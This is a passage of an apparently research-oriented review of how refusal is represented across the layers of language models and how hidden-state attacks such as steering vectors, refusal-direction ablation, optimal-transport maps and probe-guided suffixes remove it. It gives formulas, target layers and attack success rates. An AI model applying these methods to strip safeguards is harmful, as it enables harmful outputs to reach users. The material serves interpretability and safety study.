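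If the attacker adds the same vector at every step, the model can get stuck repeating the compliant opening word. Suppose the first word of a refusal leads the compliant word by 8 logits, and the vector gives the compliant word an advantage of 10 over every other token. Ignoring the rescaling of the original logits, the compliant word then leads by 2 at the first step. At the second step, the natural next word might lead a repetition of the opening word by 6 without the vector. The vector turns this into a lead of 4 for the repetition, which makes it about 55 times as likely as the natural word. The model then writes the opening word again, and the same can happen at the third step.

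As $d$ gets longer, $h$ has less effect on the logits. In the limit, the logits depend only on the direction of $d$, so the model produces the same next-token probabilities at every step and for every prompt.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze this kind of collapse in a simplified model that maps a hidden state straight to logits and has learned its training data perfectly. They steer it with $\alpha$ times the difference between average hidden states in contexts that express a concept and contexts that don't. Their definitions imply that the probability of token $z$ in context $c$ becomes

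$$p_\alpha(z\mid c) \;\propto\; p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. This is a constant bias with an adjustable strength. As $\alpha$ grows, most tokens become more likely, reach a peak and then decline, and words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. Eventually, nearly all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest $M(z)$.

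Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that there should be a useful range of strengths in which the model favors the intended words but still has a variety to choose from. They tested their predictions on eleven language models. Their simplified model has no layers between the hidden state and the logits, so it resembles an attack at the last layer more closely than one at a middle layer.

In math experiments by Sinii and colleagues, adding only a constant bias vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained version. The vector worked mainly by making the response start with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt of the original model recovered about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

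In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector helped less and mostly made the word "Step" more likely. When the software always picked the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector helped at the first token but disrupted the rest of the answer because it could not change with position.

A vector added at a middle layer can avoid this problem because it can change something more general than the preference for a particular word, such as how acceptable the request appears. The remaining layers can then translate that change into whichever word fits next. An attacker can also recompute a late perturbation at every step. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026), for example, uses a probe to set the strength separately for each hidden state, although the direction at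 each layer stays the same. Near the output, even an attacker who could choose any perturbation at each step would have to know which words to favor, because the model has hardly any computation left to determine them.

### Success rates and broken text in two models

If this account is right, attacks in late layers should often remove refusals without producing usable answers. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) provides a good test because it reports both attack success and text quality at a range of depths.

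From sets of harmful and harmless requests, they estimate how hidden states vary at the final prompt position. They then use optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible, to find a map $T(h) = Ah+b$ that makes the harmful states resemble the harmless ones. The size and direction of the change depend on $h$, unlike those of a random perturbation or a fixed vector. To compare layers, they apply the map at one layer at a time, judge the answers with Llama Guard 2, and measure perplexity on ordinary text.

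| Model | Injection layer | Relative depth | Judged harmful | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | none | none | 1.3% | 8.01 |
| | 5 of 40 | 0.13 | 0.6% | 8.14 |
| | 11 of 40 | 0.28 | 34.0% | 8.62 |
| | 17 of 40 | 0.43 | 82.4% | 8.59 |
| | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | 73.0% | 9.52 |
| | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 74.8% | 11.30 |
| | 38 of 40 | 0.95 | 81.8% | 14.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | none | none | 3.1% | 6.63 |
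| | 12 of 48 | 0.25 | 5.0% | 6.69 |
| | 21 of 48 | 0.44 | 43.4% | 7.49 |
| | 30 of 48 | 0.63 | 66.7% | 12.12 |
| | 39 of 48 | 0.81 | 27.7% | 8.07 |
| | 45 of 48 | 0.94 | 23.3% | 7.46 |

When attacked at layer 38, Llama-2-13B-Chat typically repeated the word "Sure" hundreds of times. Nanfack and colleagues report this collapse across all 159 test requests, so the 81.8% success rate there is almost entirely a judging error. They also describe repetition at layer 32, which makes the high success rates in the last fifth of the layers doubtful as well. Attacks at layer 17 had a similar success rate, but the model's answers were fluent and organized.

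A constant bias would likely produce a word like "Sure." The map moves hidden states toward those at the end of a harmless prompt, where the model is about to begin a helpful answer. In late layers, such a state may specify little more than the answer's first word. Because the map stays active during generation, it could keep returning the model to the start of its answer. This explanation fits the output closely, but Nanfack and colleagues didn't test it.

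The damage was worse than the perplexity of 14.90 suggests. If a bias shifted 46% of the probability to one unwanted token at every step, and left the proportions among the others unchanged, perplexity would rise from 8.01 to about 14.9. A model that always picks its most likely token could then repeat the unwanted one almost without interruption.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct doesn't follow this pattern. At layer 45 of 48, the attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time and perplexity was close to normal. Text quality was worst at layer 30, where the attack also worked best. So intervening late doesn't necessarily ruin the text. The derivation implies only that a constant push strong enough to overturn a refusal at the first token will also act on the second. The map for layer 45 may have been too weak to overturn the refusal or damage the text.

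Nanfack and colleagues suggest instead that safety is more distributed across the deeper layers in Qwen, and mention active suppression as a possible cause of the decline. Only three layers follow layer 45, which leaves little room for suppression, though the final layer can change a hidden state considerably. Another possibility is that Qwen begins harmless answers with a wider variety of words, in which case the average harmless state would favor none of them strongly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because it didn't hold the relative perturbation size constant across layers.

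## How the refusal signal forms in the middle layers

The single-layer attack by Nanfack and colleagues on Llama-2-13B-Chat almost never worked when applied after layer 5 but usually worked when applied after layer 17. It probably failed at layer 5 because the model hadn't yet worked out much about the request that an attacker could usefully change. The failure can't be due to too little remaining computation, because 35 layers are still to come. To check what the model has worked out at each depth, researchers use probes, the simple classifiers that guided some of the attacks in the layer sweeps, to read a property of the request from the hidden states. They then change the hidden states along the direction a probe uses and see whether the model stops refusing.

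### Reading harmfulness with a probe

To train a probe, an experimenter runs the language model on requests labeled harmful or harmless, records the hidden state $h$ at the final prompt token after layer $l$, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Hidden states with $w\cdot h+b=0$ get a probability of one half, and together they make up the probe's decision boundary. Each layer has its own probe, whose accuracy on new requests shows how easily a weighted sum can recover the label at that depth.

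Winninger and colleagues trained such probes on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. They paired each of 60 harmful requests with a harmless version that differed by only a few words, so that the probes could learn little from sentence structure. Accuracy was 79% after layer 1, 86% after layer 2 and 95% after layer 3, then stayed between 96% and 100%. The early rise is clear, but with so few requests, differences of one or two percentage points between layers are not meaningful.

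A much larger test comes from Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*. They used 9,982 requests and had a language model rewrite harmful ones in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. They also kept similar requests together when they split the data, to stop a probe from scoring well on near-copies of its training examples. These are the results for their linear probes:

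| Model | Layers | Accuracy after layer 1 | First layer above 95% | First layer at 99% | Accuracy after last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 88.9% | 4 | 10 | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 36 | 89.0% | 8 | 17 | 99.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 64 | 88.2% | 6 | 21 | 98.8% |

In all three models, the probes reached 99% accuracy in the first half of the layers, at relative depths between 0.33 and 0.47. The best probes in that half scored 99.3%, 99.2% and 99.5%. After that, accuracy hardly changed. With about 1,500 test requests, the standard error near 99% is about a quarter of a percentage point, so most of the differences between later layers could be noise.

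The gain from 89% to 99% represents a large change in the hidden states. If the harmful and harmless states form two bell curves of equal width along the probe's direction, a boundary halfway between them classifies 89% of requests correctly when the centers are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. An accuracy of 99.3% requires a gap of about 4.9 standard deviations. By this measure, the gap between the two classes doubles from the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to the tenth.

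Collu and colleagues labeled requests by the kind of dataset they came from, not by whether each tested model refused them, though they describe their probes as detecting refusal. Before labeling, they discarded harmful-looking requests that a safety-trained model didn't refuse. Models differ in what they refuse, and Collu and colleagues acknowledge that this could contribute to the high accuracy in early layers. A probe after layer 1 may mostly be detecting alarming words. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B is also an unusual test of refusal, since its developers built it to classify text for safety.

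Chen and colleagues point out that a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests may learn something other than refusal. For example, if the harmless requests are about baking and the harmful ones are about weapons, the same hidden states can train a probe for refusal, ethics or topic. To address this, they steer the model on the harmful requests, have a judge label each answer, and add the steered hidden states to the training data. The same request can then appear with both labels, which makes the topic a poor guide to the label. They also repeatedly drew 100 pairs of requests and trained on half of them. Test accuracy varied most in the early layers, where it depended heavily on the sample.

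### The refusal direction

A probe reveals what information is available, but the model may not use that information. The best-known test of whether it does is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each layer $l$ and each token position $i$ between the end of the request and the start of the answer, they averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference:

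$$r_i^{\,l} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h_i^{\,l}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h_i^{\,l}(x)$$

They then used one of these vectors, $r$, in two ways. To cause refusals, they added it to the hidden states at the layer it came from. To prevent refusals, they removed each hidden state's component along it, at every layer and every position:

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

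Ablation removes the component of a hidden state $h$ along the refusal direction $\hat r$. For example, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the component along $\hat r$ is $1.2+0.8 = 2$. Subtracting $2\hat r = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$.

Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga, and ablating it made them answer harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 159 HarmBench requests in six Llama-2 and Qwen models. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), ablation succeeded between 61% and 80% of the time. With the default system prompt, the Qwen models remained just as vulnerable, but the success rates for the three Llama-2 models fell to between 4% and 23%. Something other than this one direction evidently supports refusal in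 Llama-2, at least with that prompt. Ablation did little general damage, changing MMLU accuracy by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family.

Arditi and colleagues had to choose one vector per model from all the layers and positions. They picked the one whose ablation reduced refusal most, provided that adding it could also cause refusal and that ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. The selected vectors came from these layers:

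| Family | Sizes | Selected layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 15 of 24, 17 of 32, 23 of 40, 62 of 80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi | 6B, 34B | 20 of 32, 37 of 60 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 10 of 18, 14 of 28 | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 14 of 32, 26 of 40, 21 of 80 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 12 of 32, 25 of 80 | 0.38, 0.31 |

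The median relative depth is 0.56, but the range is wide, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are well below the rest. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers because a vector from there might only stop the model from writing the first word of a refusal. The table shows where the best vector came from, which isn't necessarily where an attack works best, since the ablation covered every layer and only the addition test changed a single layer.

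Later work has kept the method but questioned whether a single direction represents refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* already notes that the vector might represent harm or danger instead. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing requests that were refused with requests that weren't, so the labels depend on the model's behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes 11 refusal directions per model and finds that steering along different ones produces different types of refusal, such as an appeal to the model's own limitations. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues) argues that using several directions suppresses refusal better than using one.

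### From a harmful request to a word of refusal

Part of the signal reaches the end of the prompt through attention. The attention part of each layer is made up of parallel units called heads. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads whose output at the final position pointed most strongly along the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the request. When the researchers appended a meaningless-looking suffix optimized to prevent refusal, the heads attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. The analysis covers one suffix and one small model, though Winninger and colleagues saw a similar shift of attention when they compared successful and unsuccessful suffixes.

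An experimenter can interpret a layer's refusal direction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *SCANS*, did this for three groups of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The top ten tokens for layers 10 to 20 included "rejected", "impossible", "reject" and "cannot". The tokens for layers 0 to 9 and 21 to 31 were mostly word fragments, and none related to refusal. Vectors from the middle layers therefore make refusal words more likely when added to the residual stream.

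The first ten layers could represent refusal even though no refusal words appear when their hidden states are decoded with the unembedding matrix. That matrix is trained to decode the final layer's hidden states, so it may not work on earlier layers that represent refusal in a different form.

The missing refusal words in late layers are more surprising, and Winninger and colleagues found something different in Llama-3.2-1B. After layers 10 to 12 of 16, the refusal direction gave high scores to "cannot", "neither" and "never". After layer 13, the list of high-scoring words began with "I" and also contained "refuses" and "refused". After layers 14 and 15, it contained only "I" and the Vietnamese word for "I". Llama's refusals usually begin with "I", so the direction seems to narrow from representing the idea of refusing to representing the next token. This supports Arditi and colleagues' decision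 to exclude the last layers. Cao and colleagues may have missed such a change because they summarized 11 layers with a single vector, or Llama-2-7B-Chat may differ.

Winninger and colleagues also estimated how much each part of Llama-3.2-1B directly raises the score of "I" relative to "Here", a typical first word of a compliant answer. The MLP part of layer 13 and the attention part of layer 14 contributed most. In this model, a probe can identify a harmful request by layer 3, and the refusal direction corresponds to words of refusal by layer 10, a few layers before these largest contributions.

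### Moving a state onto the boundary or past it

Ablation works well, but the formula doesn't show why removing a component should make a model comply. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, explain it as an attack on a probe that separates refused requests from answered ones, with the refusal direction as the probe's weight vector. To get a harmful request past the probe, an attacker has to move the request's hidden state across the decision boundary, and ablation moves it exactly onto the boundary.

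With $\hat r$ as the probe's weight vector, the score is $\hat r\cdot h+b$, which is positive on the refusal side. To give a state the score $-m$, an attacker can use

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h + b + m)\,\hat r$$

Setting $m=0$ moves the state to the nearest point on the boundary. If $b$ is also zero, the formula is the same as the one for ablation. Winninger and colleagues found that their probes had $b$ close to zero and weight vectors close to the refusal direction, so the two operations should give nearly the same result.

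In the earlier example, $h=(2,1)$ has a score of 2, which the probe converts to a refusal probability of 0.88. Ablation brings the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. With a margin of $m=1$, the attacker subtracts $3\hat r = (1.8, 2.4)$ and gets $(0.2,-1.4)$, which has a score of $-1$ and a probability of 0.27.

A hidden state on the boundary between refusal and compliance can easily slip back into refusal. Piras and colleagues therefore push states past the boundary in a fixed direction, by a margin they optimize, and call the method Controlled Latent-space Evasion. One version recalculates the push for every generated token, while the other calculates it once, at the end of the prompt, and adds the same vector everywhere from then on. Both kept the model's states on the compliant side throughout the first generated tokens, whereas ordinary ablation let them drift in and out of the refusal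 region. Across 15 models, including multimodal and reasoning models, the method succeeded more often than earlier ablation methods and specialized jailbreaks.

Piras and colleagues also optimized which layers to change, and the chosen range skips the early ones. The plots that accompany *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* suggest why. They show the hidden states along the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. In early layers, refused and answered requests overlap along this direction, so moving a state along it has little to do with refusal. In the middle layers, the two groups separate, and the attack can place a harmful request well inside the region of answered requests.

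The overlap could be consistent with the probes' 95% accuracy after three to eight layers if the information that separates the classes is present early on but accounts for only a small part of the variation between hidden states. A probe can use whichever direction separates the classes best, even if the states vary very little along it. The first principal component of an early layer may instead reflect the length or topic of the request.

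### How later layers restore the signal

An early change can also fail because later layers restore the refusal signal. Winninger and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.2-1B on 60 harmful requests. They changed hidden states after layers 5, 8, 10 and 14, each time reversing the component along that layer's refusal direction, so a component of 2 became $-2$. The states moved to the compliant side at each of these layers and then drifted back toward refusal, most visibly at layers 11 to 13. They didn't return to normal in other respects, since they still formed a separate cluster in the deep layers.

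Winninger and colleagues suggest that steering produces hidden states the model would never reach on its own, and that later layers correct them. A simpler possibility is that later layers recompute the refusal signal from information the attack left in place. Suppose the refusal component is 2 after layer 5, and each later layer adds 1 as long as other features of the hidden states still indicate a harmful request. If an attacker reverses the component after layer 5, it goes from $-2$ to 0 by layer 7 and reaches 3 by layer 10. Without the attack, it would be 7 after layer 10. Reversing it there instead requires a shift of 14 rather than 4, but the component starts at $-7$ and is still negative after layer 16. These numbers are invented, but they show how an early attack could fail without any mechanism that detects and repairs tampering.

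The refusal direction also changes with depth, which would weaken a push applied at an early layer. Winninger and colleagues compared the directions from different layers in four small models. In layers beyond about two-thirds of the model's depth, the directions had cosine similarities near 1, and a probe trained on one late layer worked well on other late layers. Early directions were less consistent. If the directions at layers 5 and 10 have a cosine similarity of 0.3, for instance, a push of length 4 along the first contributes only 1.2 along the second, even if the layers in between don't change it.

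A second experiment in the same study tested how many layers an attack has to influence. It used subspace rerouting, in which an optimizer searches for a text suffix that makes the probes at chosen layers classify a harmful request as harmless. With a suffix of only three tokens, the results for Llama-3.2-1B depended strongly on the choice of layers:

| Layers whose probes the suffix targeted | Success |
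|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 5 and 14 | 54% |
| 5, 10 and 14 | 100% |

Suffixes that targeted only layer 5 made the probe classify the request as harmless at that layer. In the layers just above, the probe classified it as harmful again, and the model refused every time. When the suffix targeted layers 5 and 14, failed attempts showed the same reversal in the middle layers. In successful attempts, the estimated probability that the request was harmless stayed around 0.6 until it rose near the final layers. Targeting layer 10 as well kept this probability close to 1 through the final layer.

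These rates aren't success rates for hidden-state attacks, because subspace rerouting changes only the input text. The model still computes every layer, including layer 5, from that text. A suffix chosen to fool one probe may exploit a quirk of that probe and leave most of the evidence of harm intact for later layers to use. Xu and colleagues saw a similar recovery after changing hidden states at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to attacks that change the text.

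The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their depth. Layer 10 alone might have been enough, or three early layers might have failed. Winninger and colleagues say they didn't have time to compare enough combinations to draw a conclusion.

A better score on the probes doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. In one run, 92 of 160 candidate suffixes produced a jailbreak, but the candidate with the best score failed. Some suffixes that scored well on the probes led the model to answer a request about a weapon with a trivial computer program named after the weapon. Winninger and colleagues attribute this to the probes' training data, which consisted mostly of hacking requests and had few examples of other kinds of harm.

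### Why the middle could be the most sensitive

The different kinds of evidence fit a fairly simple account, which would explain why attack success in the layer sweeps tended to peak around the middle. In the first few layers, the refusal signal is weak or tangled up with other properties of the request, and many later layers can rebuild it after an attack. By the middle layers, the signal is strong enough to target, and enough layers remain to turn the altered signal into a coherent answer to the request. Near the output, the signal has narrowed to a preference for certain words, and little computation remains to produce a different response.

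Probe accuracy for the refusal signal stays near its maximum from the middle layers to the last one, so it can't explain why some attacks lose their effect in late layers. Collu and colleagues also found that the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the most useful to an attacker. They used linear probes to guide a search over prompt wordings for Qwen-3.6-27B, which again changes the input and not the hidden states. The search succeeded on 32% of requests with a probe after layer 1, 82% with one after layer 10, and 73% with one after layer 32, the most accurate of the three. On the two smaller models, the probes seem to have mattered little, because the search worked about as well when the researchers made it favor prompts that looked more likely to be refused.

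Cao and colleagues compared layers more directly, though their aim was to stop Llama-2-7B-Chat from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Subtracting refusal vectors at layers 0 to 9 ruined the model's text, raising perplexity from 7.8 to 2,946. Subtracting them at layers 10 to 20 gave a perplexity of 9.3 and reduced false refusals on one benchmark from 58% to 9%. At layers 21 to 31, perplexity was slightly lower, at 8.2, and false refusals fell to 12%.

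The results for the early layers fit the account well, although some of the damage there may be due to the length of the vectors relative to the hidden states. The results for the late layers fit it less well, since those layers were almost as effective as the middle ones. The difference was larger on a second benchmark, where false refusals fell from 54% to 0.3% with the middle layers and to 7% with the late ones. Harmless requests may also be an easier test for late layers, because the model already tended to help with many of them.

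The account is also more convincing for directed attacks than for random ones. A random vector has only a small component along the refusal direction, so adding it rarely pushes a hidden state directly across the boundary. It could still weaken the refusal signal indirectly. If the random vector is as long as the hidden state, normalization shrinks every original component to about 71% of its usual size, including the one along the refusal direction. If later layers trigger refusal only when that component exceeds some threshold, this reduction could make the model comply with borderline requests.

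## Whether the most vulnerable layer is where refusal is computed

Random perturbations broke refusal in Llama-3.1-8B most often at layers 16 and 17 of 32, which suggests but does not prove that the model decides whether to refuse at about that depth. Damaging the part that performs a function usually stops the function, but so can damaging a part that the function only depends on, as when cutting a power cable stops a computer.

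The injection layer also does not pinpoint where refusal is computed, because a successful attack there is evidence about both the layers before it and those after it.

### Four claims about one layer

The statement that a layer matters for refusal can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test:

- The layer contains information about refusal. A probe tests this.
- The layer writes refusal, meaning that what it adds to the residual stream pushes the model toward refusing. Researchers can compare the stream just before and just after the addition.
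- The layer passes refusal on, because its hidden state carries a signal that earlier layers wrote and later layers use. Erasing or replacing the signal at that depth tests this.
- The layer is easy to disturb. A push of a given relative size there changes the output a lot, whatever the output is about. The test is to apply the same push and measure an unrelated behavior.

A successful attack on a layer mainly supports the claims that the layer passes refusal on and is easy to disturb. Finding information in a layer is a weak test of its role in refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports that three kinds of prompt were already separable at layer 1, but their relationship with refusal became more pronounced only at later layers.

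### A toy model of refusal

Suppose a model keeps a refusal score in the residual stream. If the request is harmful, each layer from 10 to 20 reads a harm signal and adds 1, so the score ends at 11. The model refuses if the final score is 4 or more.

Erasing the score after layer 14 sets it to 0, but layers 15 to 20 add 6 back and the model refuses. Erasing it after layer 17 works because the three remaining layers add only 3. An attacker who removes the harm signal instead has to act early. If the signal is gone before layer 10, no layer adds to the score.

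| Attack after layer | Final score if the attacker erases the score | Final score if the attacker removes the harm signal | Final score if the attacker does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11, refuses | 0, complies | 0, complies |
| 12 | 8, refuses | 3, complies | 0, complies |
| 14 | 6, refuses | 5, refuses | 0, complies |
| 17 | 3, complies | 8, refuses | 0, complies |
| 20 | 0, complies | 11, refuses | 0, complies |

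Erasing the score works from layer 17 onward, and removing the harm signal works up to layer 12. Neither attack works alone from layer 13 to layer 16, although those layers contribute exactly as much to refusal as the others. Subtracting 8 from the score instead of erasing it works after any layer, because the order of the additions doesn't change the sum. Experimenters who each used one of these three attacks on the same model could therefore find a late peak in vulnerability, an early peak and no peak, respectively.

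*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) removed the refusal direction from only the last few layers of four real models that otherwise refused at least 92% of harmful requests. This eliminated refusal at every starting layer tested, even when the direction was removed from the final layer alone. In a separate control, removing a random direction changed nothing. The refusal signal evidently reaches the final layer, but this doesn't show that it is computed there, or that the models gave useful answers once they stopped refusing.

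The toy model's later layers add the same amount whatever the attacker does, but a real model's later layers can change their output in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled single layers of a language model and found that later layers partly compensated. This was clearest when layer 23 of 32 was disabled, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes to later layers' direct contributions.

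*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent compensation is opposition already present in the intact model. If one component contributes 5 and another responds to it by contributing −2, removing the first also removes the second's response, so the output falls by 3 rather than 5. This looks like compensation, but the second component has only stopped opposing the first. Either real compensation or this existing opposition can make a layer that contributes a lot to refusal look unimportant.

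### The case for localization

Activation patching is the usual causal test. Experimenters run the model on a harmful request and a matching harmless one, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did this at every layer with 256 pairs of requests. They had used three training methods to teach base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. For every model and method, patching had its largest effect in late layers, much later than the layers where random attacks on Llama worked best.

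Some of this follows from the method, because copying the final position's hidden state after the last layer transfers the whole decision, regardless of which layers computed it. The depth at which the effect starts to rise is more informative about where refusal is computed. In Llama, with two of the three training methods, the effect was lowest at layer 12 and rose gradually from there.

Patching smaller parts of the model locates the effect more precisely. In Llama, after plain fine-tuning on example answers, the largest effect was in one attention head at layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training on written reasoning, most of the effect was in the layer 31 MLP, and after training with a preference-based method, it was spread over many MLPs. All three versions had the same base model and similar training data, so a correct map of refusal in one version may not hold for another.

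The strongest evidence that refusal is localized comes from studies of individual attention heads and neurons. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 50 attention heads mediated safety in Llama models, 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety, and changing a single neuron was enough to bypass refusal. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified a small fraction of heads that strongly suppress refusal.

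Other attempts to find a few decisive parts have failed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched 15 heads in a Llama model. The most effective heads, all in late layers, each reversed 3 of 49 unnecessary refusals, and none of the 15 reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) disabled the top three features in each of four successful jailbreaks and stopped none of them, though four cases are very few. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in gpt-oss-20b, removing the refusal direction found at the end of the prompt coherently reversed only 4% of refusals. Siu and colleagues had much more success steering the larger gpt-oss-120b, so the method or the model's size may matter.

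Redundancy could explain much of the disagreement. In the toy model, disabling one of the 11 writing layers lowers the score from 11 to 10, and the model still refuses. The attacker has to disable eight of them to make the model comply. Researchers who remove parts one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them matters, while those who remove a large group would find that the group is decisive.

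Patching can also produce false positives. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied a jailbreak that forces the answer to open with a cooperative phrase. Replacing the hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state from harmful requests restored refusal in 100% of cases. But the average state from harmless requests restored it equally well at every layer. The replacement had broken the forced opening, and the model went back to refusing. Without the harmless-request control, the experiment would have looked like proof that the copied state carried the refusal.

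### Success at a layer is weak evidence of location

Random vectors can break refusal even though they contain no information about where a model represents it. Optimized vectors use the model's structure, but their success is hard to interpret for a different reason.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment training to search for the best edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations were as effective as aligning the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behavior. If the same holds for refusal, then the better an attacker optimizes an attack on a layer, the weaker its success is as evidence that refusal is computed there.

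The most careful comparison of location and control is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which used causal tracing on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Causal tracing adds noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject so that the model no longer produces the right completion. It then restores clean hidden states over a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. If restoring the states around layer 15 brings most of it back, those states presumably carry the fact.

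They then edited the weights at one layer at a time to replace each fact with a false one, testing whether edits work best at layers with large tracing effects. The tracing effect explained only 1.6% of the variance in editing success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. The two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for their main editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative.

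Editing succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor result, since success varied little among the others. This makes the finding easier to explain, but it is still a problem for localization because the experimenters could overwrite a fact at almost any layer.

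Refusal may behave differently from factual recall, because suppressing a response through the hidden states is a different task from replacing a fact through the weights. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble the tracing test, tracing predicted editing success somewhat better, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

Two recent studies of other behaviors had similar results. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics problems. Several layers wrote the sign along a shared direction, so an intervention that missed some of them failed, and in a Qwen model other layers counteracted the error. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that static maps of where a model represents something added little to forecasts of whether an intervention would work, while trying a weak version of the intervention first was much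 more informative. An attacker would therefore probably learn more from a quick trial than from such a map.

### Detecting harm and writing a refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In Kwon's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the forced opening reduced refusals from 100% to 3%. A probe at the end of the prompt gave answered requests an average harmfulness score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused requests. The forced opening couldn't have changed these scores, because the model processes the prompt first. Still, the result shows that a strong harm signal isn't enough for refusal.

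Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured the two steps separately in 18 pairs of base and safety-trained models. To detect recognition, they trained probes on what each attention or MLP part adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they decoded each hidden state $h$ into logits $z(h)$ with the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, and computed

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

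where $\mathcal R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $\mathcal C$ a set typical of compliance. The amount that a part writes is the change in this score when the model adds the part's output. They then subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

Attention outputs, especially in early layers, carried the clearest information about harm. The base models already had this information, and safety training didn't systematically improve it. But it did increase the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 models. The final quarter of the layers typically supplied 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution, up from 23% in the base models.

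The late concentration may be somewhat exaggerated, because the unembedding matrix decodes late hidden states better than early ones. Weng and colleagues therefore ran a path-cutting experiment. They copied the attention outputs for a harmful request into the run on a harmless one, over a band of layers. In a second condition, they made the same change but restored the harmless run's own MLP outputs in a later band. If the later MLPs turn recognition into refusal, restoring their outputs should block the effect of the copied attention outputs.

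In Gemma4-12B, copying in attention outputs from harmful requests raised refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the MLPs lowered them to 16. In the other direction, attention outputs from harmless requests raised compliance with harmful ones from 4 to 22, and restoring the MLPs lowered it to 5. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were less clear-cut. Copying the attention outputs raised refusals of harmless requests from 11 to 24, and restoring the MLPs lowered them to 14, but compliance with harmful requests rose only from 8 to 10. Replacing what a band of attention layers added at one position was evidently not enough to stop Llama from refusing harmful requests.

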